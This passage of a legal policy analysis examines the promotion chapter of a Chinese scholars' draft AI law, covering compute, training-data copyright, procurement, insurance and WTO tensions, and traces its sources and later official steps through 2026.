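Under Article 28, the state would regularly publish problems it wants AI to solve in areas such as public services, healthcare and finance, together with demonstration projects. This could help a young company more than another grant would. Companies with a working product often struggle to find a first large customer, and the list would show them where to look, although the article doesn't guarantee anyone a contract.

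Under Article 29, the state would fund basic and applied basic research, support start-ups and give tax credits to companies running "key projects". Cheng wanted considerably broader support. She proposed a larger tax deduction for AI research spending and tax relief on venture capital investments, which could reach companies that officials had not selected. The CASS group would use tax credits to reward spending on safety, which Article 29 does not do.

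Article 29 also requires government buyers to give priority to "safe and reliable" AI. Public agencies buy a lot of software, so this could be worth more to the industry than the grants. But the article doesn't specify who decides what is safe and reliable. A large company with test results and staff to prepare the paperwork would probably qualify more easily.

Article 26 encourages developers and providers to buy insurance and insurers to design suitable products, but insurers could ignore it. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the draft as introducing AI insurance and creating a safety net for innovators. Two other articles have more force. Article 44 lets insurers raise premiums or end a contract if an insured company neglects safety, and Article 91 lets an injured person claim directly from the insurer.

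### Which clauses have legal force

In most of the chapter's clauses, the state "supports", "encourages" or "promotes" something. Others impose duties, grant a power or change private rights. Several articles appear more than once in the table because they contain more than one type of clause.

| Legal effect | Articles | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes private rights | 24 | Training on copyrighted data without permission or payment |
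| Imposes duties on companies | 15, 20, 24 | Secure hardware, inspections of data centres, sharing data revenue, marking sources |
| Gives officials a power | 16 | Replacing the operator of a failing data centre |
| Imposes duties on government | 14, 18, 21, 27–31 | Writing plans, opening public data, preferring safe and reliable AI |
| Supports or encourages | 15–23, 25–31 | Building datasets, publishing code, buying insurance |

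The duties on companies would be the easiest to enforce. A data centre that used untrustworthy hardware could face the draft's general penalties under Article 82. Officials would find it harder to punish a company for sharing data revenue unreasonably, because Article 20 gives so little guidance.

The draft provides much weaker remedies when government fails in its duties. If a province never built its data pool, a company would have no claim under the draft. Article 40 lets people and organisations go to court only when an AI provider refuses or ignores a request to exercise their rights. Article 92 allows public interest lawsuits when someone provides AI unlawfully and harms many people, which wouldn't cover a missing subsidy.

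Article 84, the liability chapter's rule for state bodies that develop, provide or use AI, relies on orders from higher authorities and discipline for officials. It also provides for punishing officials who neglect their duties. An official who ignored the data pool might face a sanction, but that wouldn't give a company any data or compensation. General administrative law might help a company that was refused a subsidy despite meeting the published conditions. That would require a detailed scheme setting out those conditions, and Chapter II doesn't contain one.

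Wang and colleagues say that local AI promotion rules mostly repeat existing provisions without creating new legal norms. Much of Chapter II has the same weakness. Article 24 is the clear exception, since a developer could rely on it in court without waiting for an official to fund or build anything.

### A small firm training a language model

A hypothetical company of fifteen people wants to train a Chinese-language model to answer small businesses' questions about employment law. It rents its compute and hopes to train the model on statutes, government guidance, academic papers, posts from an online forum and a set of expert answers that a publisher sells to AI developers.

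Article 16 would give the company some reason to expect access to a public compute platform, but not a particular number of hours or price. If the owner of its data centre went bankrupt, the takeover power might save a training run already under way. The company wouldn't have to meet Article 15's hardware rule because it doesn't build data centres, but the data centre's owner might pass on the cost of complying. Article 17's catalogue could help the company find a model to build on, and Article 19 might increase the supply of open-source models.

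Data would probably remain the company's main problem. The statutes are already free to use, and Article 21 might bring more government guidance. Article 24 would let the company train on academic papers it could lawfully obtain, if it met the conditions and marked the sources, but wouldn't require CNKI to open its database. The company would have to buy the expert answers because they were created for training. The forum posts might contain personal information, and the platform could sue over scraping.

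Sun Jingzhou (2024), in *人工智能训练的版权困境及其出路*, argues that small AI companies face both high negotiating costs and refusals from large content platforms. Sun proposes requiring those platforms to declare that they will license their material on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and requiring large AI companies to make every effort to obtain permission. Sun's proposal might be more useful to this company than Article 24, because it deals with access as well as permission. It would also cost the company more, because licences on these terms are rarely free.

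The other articles would help less directly. Article 28 might help the firm find a city government that wanted an employment-law assistant, and Article 29 would favour its product if officials judged the product safe and reliable. Article 30 might produce more engineers, but larger companies could outbid the firm for them. The firm would probably not get the tax credits, which go to key projects. It could buy insurance if an insurer offered a suitable policy.

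The company would still have to assess its model's risks before launch and improve the accuracy and diversity of its training data under Article 45. Cheng warns that identical duties can give large companies a competitive advantage. For small firms, she recommends simpler filing, fewer details to register, and help with sandbox entry and testing fees. The draft includes none of this relief and mentions small and medium-sized firms only in connection with public compute and public data.

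The company might also consider releasing its model as free and open-source. Read literally, Article 95 puts such AI outside the law, so the company would not be bound by the draft's duties but might also lose the protection of Article 24. A later academic proposal for the AI law would address this more directly by clarifying the fair use rules for training open-source foundation models, MLex reported in April 2025.

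## Chinese industrial policy and the case for writing promotion into law

Most of the promises in Chapter II were already government policy when the scholars wrote it, so the case for a statute depends on whether it would add something that plans and budgets can't. The overlap also makes the draft's influence hard to judge, because later official measures that resemble it may come from the same policies.

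### Where the clauses come from

The oldest main source is the State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Han quotes its goal of making China's AI theory, technology and applications world-leading by 2030. The draft's Article 14 supports the same three areas in the same order. Yang quotes the plan's call for a ubiquitous, secure and efficient system of intelligent infrastructure, and Article 22 of the draft has almost the same phrase.

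The draft's articles on compute follow a newer programme. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which steers data centres towards inland regions with cheaper power and land. In December 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and other bodies issued a plan for a national compute network that would combine general-purpose computing, AI computing and supercomputing. Article 16, published less than three months later, lists the same three types of computing.

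Article 20 takes its terms from a December 2022 policy of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council on data as a factor of production. That policy separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it, without settling who owns it. The draft adopts the idea of sharing data revenue but not the three rights. The policy also lets governments explore charging for public data that serves industry. Article 21 guarantees small firms fair use of open data but not free use, so they could be charged for using the public data pools.

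The term "independent controllability" in Article 18 is harder to trace to one document because similar language is so common in official texts. Xi Jinping, for example, told the Politburo in 2018 that China must keep core AI technologies firmly in its own hands.

The closest match is a local law, Shenzhen's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), a regulation on promoting the AI industry that took effect in November 2022.

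| Scholars' draft | Shenzhen regulation | Shared content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Articles 7 and 48 | AI in economic and social plans, and industrial policy that fits international trade norms |
| Article 19 | Article 34 | Open-source communities and a "sharing and collaboration" ecosystem |
| Article 21 | Articles 30–32 | Data standards, sharing catalogues, graded release of public data and products built on it |
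| Article 26 | Article 56 | Insurance designed for AI |
| Article 28 | Article 43 | Regular lists of problems for AI to solve, with public calls for solutions |

The draft probably borrowed from the Shenzhen regulation. Articles 14, 21 and 28 match the Shenzhen text almost phrase for phrase, which a shared policy goal doesn't explain well, although the overlap on insurance could easily be a coincidence. Zheng also writes that an AI law should sum up useful experience from local pilot legislation, and Zhou Hui of the rival CASS group cites the Shenzhen regulation by name. None of the drafters' essays identifies which clauses came from Shenzhen.

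The draft left out some of the Shenzhen regulation's more practical parts. Shenzhen's industry department must publish an annual report on how far the city has carried out its AI plan. The city can fund several teams with clearly different technical approaches to the same problem, then base later grants on their results. Low-risk products that meet advanced international standards can enter trials even if China has no standard for them yet. Grant competitions probably don't belong in a national law, but the annual report would have been easy to keep. It would have shown companies whether their province had built its data pool, which matters because the draft gives them no way to sue for one.

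### Trade norms and self-reliance

Article 14 of the scholars' draft requires industrial policies to conform to "international trade norms". The Shenzhen regulation has the same requirement, meant to help the city's AI industry expand abroad, and its Article 43 invites suppliers from inside and outside the border to offer solutions. The scholars' draft keeps the trade requirement but drops the invitation to foreign suppliers and adds several articles that favor less openness.

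The draft doesn't define "trade norms", but the term most obviously refers to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. These generally forbid a country to treat imported goods worse than domestic ones once the imports are on its market. Article 15 is the most open to challenge under them because it covers private builders as well as the state. If officials accepted only Chinese chips as "secure and trustworthy", a company that filled its data centre with foreign ones would break the law. China could invoke the WTO's national security exception, though this would be harder to defend for a data centre running shopping assistants than for one running a power grid.

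The research support in Article 18 is less of a problem. Governments everywhere pay for research. The clearest breach of WTO rules would be a grant that required the recipient to use Chinese parts, since the rules prohibit subsidies with that condition.

Government procurement under Article 29 probably complies with WTO rules, because the main rule on equal treatment exempts goods that governments buy for their own use, and China had not joined the WTO's separate procurement agreement when the draft appeared. But a preference for "safe and reliable" products can still shut foreign companies out. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems that had passed a security evaluation, and every one was Chinese. Article 62 of the draft would have regulators issue a procurement catalogue for critical AI, which could also exclude foreign companies.

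Article 79, on countermeasures, resembles clauses already in China's data security and personal information laws. It could still conflict with Article 14, because WTO members are supposed to take trade disputes to the organisation before retaliating.

Newer trade agreements could make Article 14 more demanding. Zhou Nianli, Liao Ning and Long Haiquan find in *"贸易面向型"人工智能规则* (2025) that such agreements now commonly include AI rules, such as those on removing technical barriers and preventing forced technology transfer. But they also find that countries deliberately ignore the rules on technical barriers or that those rules fail in practice. A foreign chipmaker probably couldn't rely on Article 14 for much protection.

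The drafters could reduce the tension by defining "secure and trustworthy" through published tests open to any supplier, but they wouldn't remove it. A foreign chip could pass every test, and its home government could still ban its export the following month. If the aim is to withstand such a ban, officials have to consider where a chip comes from, which neutral tests leave out.

### What the scholars want from promotion clauses

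Cheng wants the law to respond to this danger. Her essay lists three long-term weaknesses: a lack of original theory, fragile supply chains and continuing American pressure. To address them, she would write industrial policy into the law, with more public money for basic technology and key software and hardware, and financial and procurement policies that steer private capital to the weak points. She also suggests donation funds for AI research. The general idea predates the recent chip controls. Zhang Shouwen of Peking University argued in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* (2019) that the state should use planning, tax, finance and competition law to encourage the AI industry's benefits and restrict its harms.

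Cheng is convincing about the weaknesses but less so about why the remedy has to be in an AI law. China can pay for chip research from its ordinary budget, and some of the progress she wanted has come without such a law. On 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that China had made breakthroughs across the AI supply chain in the first half of the year, citing trillion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, as ITHome reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The models are good evidence that the industry can advance without an AI law, though they show little about whether its chip supply is secure.

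Zhao and Zhou Ruijue consider innovation the law's primary goal and complain that legal scholars concentrate on preventing risk and neglect it. They put the market first and want the state to step in where it fails. Besides obstruction over shared resources, they describe two such failures. A company without competitors may have little reason to improve its product, and one with a huge user base may launch inferior but compatible products to capture resources in the cheaper part of the market.

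Unlike Cheng's approach, this one lets lawmakers test whether each promotion clause addresses a market failure. Funding for basic research passes easily. Zhao and Zhou give basic algorithms as an example of something markets won't supply directly, and want the law to require the government to support them. Tax credits for "key projects" are more doubtful, since a project that officials consider important may already attract plenty of private money. The draft does little about the two failures involving dominant companies. Chapter II offers only Article 14's general promise of fair competition, so these failures would be left mostly to competition law.

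Zheng is more cautious about how much one law can settle. He wants it to state what experience has already taught and leave gaps for later laws to fill. His main example of a question without consensus is property rights in data. Leaving such questions open keeps lawmakers from writing a bad answer into a basic law, but it makes compliance harder for companies in the meantime. Under Article 20, they are supposed to share data revenue reasonably, and it is hard to know who should get what without settled rights in the data.

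Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at CASS's law institute, would wait longer before passing a unified AI law. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), he recommends starting with separate laws for particular fields and unifying them when conditions are ripe, meaning when lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing rules work. They would gain this experience from court cases and local laws. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) similarly describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward future safety rules.

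Zhi supports promotion and wants legislation to give innovation a prominent place, guarantee research funding, improve the training and recruitment of talent, and support independent controllability. He thinks the most serious gap is in rules on data, algorithms and compute, including the lawful use of training data. He disagrees with Cheng mainly about timing and form. But his conditions are so open-ended that lawmakers could always claim they hadn't yet been met. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside him, thinks the law should concentrate on a framework that identifies the values at stake and who decides what. Such a law could be ready sooner because it wouldn't need to settle every technical question.

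### Are promotion clauses only declarations?

Zhi warns that a comprehensive law may try to cover everything and end up as empty principles. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which prints English excerpts from the interview, calls this "excessive generality". Zhi's warning is about comprehensive laws in general, but it applies especially well to promotion clauses, as does Wang and colleagues' complaint that local promotion rules mostly repeat existing ones.

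State spending supports the objection. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI statute in early November 2026. Yet by October a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) had invested in a batch of projects. A clause "supporting" investment would not have increased that funding.

Zhao and Zhou's idea of a statutory duty is the best available reply. A statutory duty lasts until the legislature repeals it, whereas a plan can lapse when priorities change. Officials can also cite the duty when they argue over budgets. China's law on promoting small and medium-sized enterprises shows how concrete such a duty can be. Since 2018 it has required government departments to reserve at least 30 percent of their annual procurement budget for these firms. Anyone can check a department's figures against that requirement, but not whether the department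 has "promoted the construction of the open source ecosystem".

The objection therefore applies to most of Chapter II as written, but not to promotion clauses in general. Article 16 could guarantee small firms a share of public compute, and Article 29 could set a minimum share of spending for basic research. Neither change would need a new theory of AI law, though the finance ministry might resist both.

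In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* reported that it called for support for basic research and key algorithms, better infrastructure and ethical norms. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* observes that the new Article 20 creates no detailed compliance obligations but gives later AI rules a basis in statute. That legal basis mostly benefits regulators, and a start-up can't use the article to obtain a grant or computing time.

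The amendment gives Cheng part of what she wanted by putting state support for AI into a statute. It also supports Zhi's method, because lawmakers changed an existing law without waiting for a general one. But it is weak evidence that the scholars' draft influenced anyone. Support for research, algorithms and infrastructure has been national policy since 2017, so lawmakers could have added it without the draft.

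### Official steps in 2026

On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee published their legislative plans for the year, both quoted in Legal Daily. The State Council's plan calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. It also calls for laws on data, compute, algorithms, property rights and supply chain security, and on important uses of AI. The Standing Committee's plan keeps AI legislation among projects for research and drafting, to be deliberated only if circumstances allow.

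The government is therefore pursuing both Cheng's general law and Zhi's separate ones, but the separate laws are moving faster. In August the Standing Committee received a revision of the road traffic law that would require self-driving cars to pass a test on following traffic rules before using public roads, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Manufacturers or importers would be responsible for the cars' traffic violations. People's Daily listed the bills announced for that session in *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), and an AI law wasn't among them.

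The courts moved next. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion of 24 articles on how judges should handle AI disputes. The Beijing News's *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) picks out two rules that matter to developers:

- Courts may find that a developer who supplies code modules free and open-source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, is not liable for harm.
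- Training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public is generally not an infringement if the use stays within reasonable limits and the person hasn't clearly refused.

The first rule resembles the draft's exemptions for open source but is narrower and better designed. A developer has to disclose the risks to benefit, and the word "may" lets judges refuse. Article 95 of the draft exempts free and open-source AI from the law unconditionally.

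The second rule covers personal information rather than copyright, though it looks like a companion to Article 24. Its more obvious source is China's personal information law, which since 2021 has allowed reasonable use of lawfully public information unless the person clearly refuses. The court applied that test to training. Similarly, Cheng asked in 2024 for a rule requiring AI providers to act once notified of infringing content. The court's opinion includes such a rule, but the Civil Code already had one for online services in general.

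Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said the biggest argument during the drafting was over whether new rules would hold back technology and industry. According to 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), he defended the opinion with the phrase "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Zhang had used the same slogan two years earlier, but this is weak evidence of her influence, because the phrase is older than her essay and Shen could have taken it from many other speeches.

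The opinion is strong evidence for part of Zhi's case, because judges gave open-source developers some protection without a general law. But courts can only settle disputes over rights and liability. They can't build a data centre or create a tax credit, so the opinion doesn't show that Cheng's and Zhao's proposals are unnecessary.

In October, four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, published another unofficial draft AI law, version 1.0. Scholars told Caixin (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*, 2026) that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Cheng reported similar complaints in 2024, including overlap between model evaluations and ethics reviews. Both groups may have listened to the same industry. The emphasis on removing procedures is still welcome, because a small company would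 probably notice one fewer filing sooner than another national plan.

The NDRC returned to the subject on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its innovation and high-technology department, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin reported that the government would also speed up laws on data, compute, algorithms and important applications, and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. This largely repeats the State Council's plan from May, but the NDRC's support for the law is notable because the agency is responsible for economic planning. A text it shaped might well give promotion a large place.

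According to Legal 500, no official draft has appeared. It is unclear whether the scholars have revised theirs since March 2024. When an official text comes out, a chapter on compute, data and talent will be weak evidence that the scholars influenced it, because every policy since 2017 has also supported these. It would be much better evidence if the text included Article 16's power to take over a failing data centre or Article 24's combination of free training with a duty to mark sources, because neither comes from the national plans or the Shenzhen regulation.
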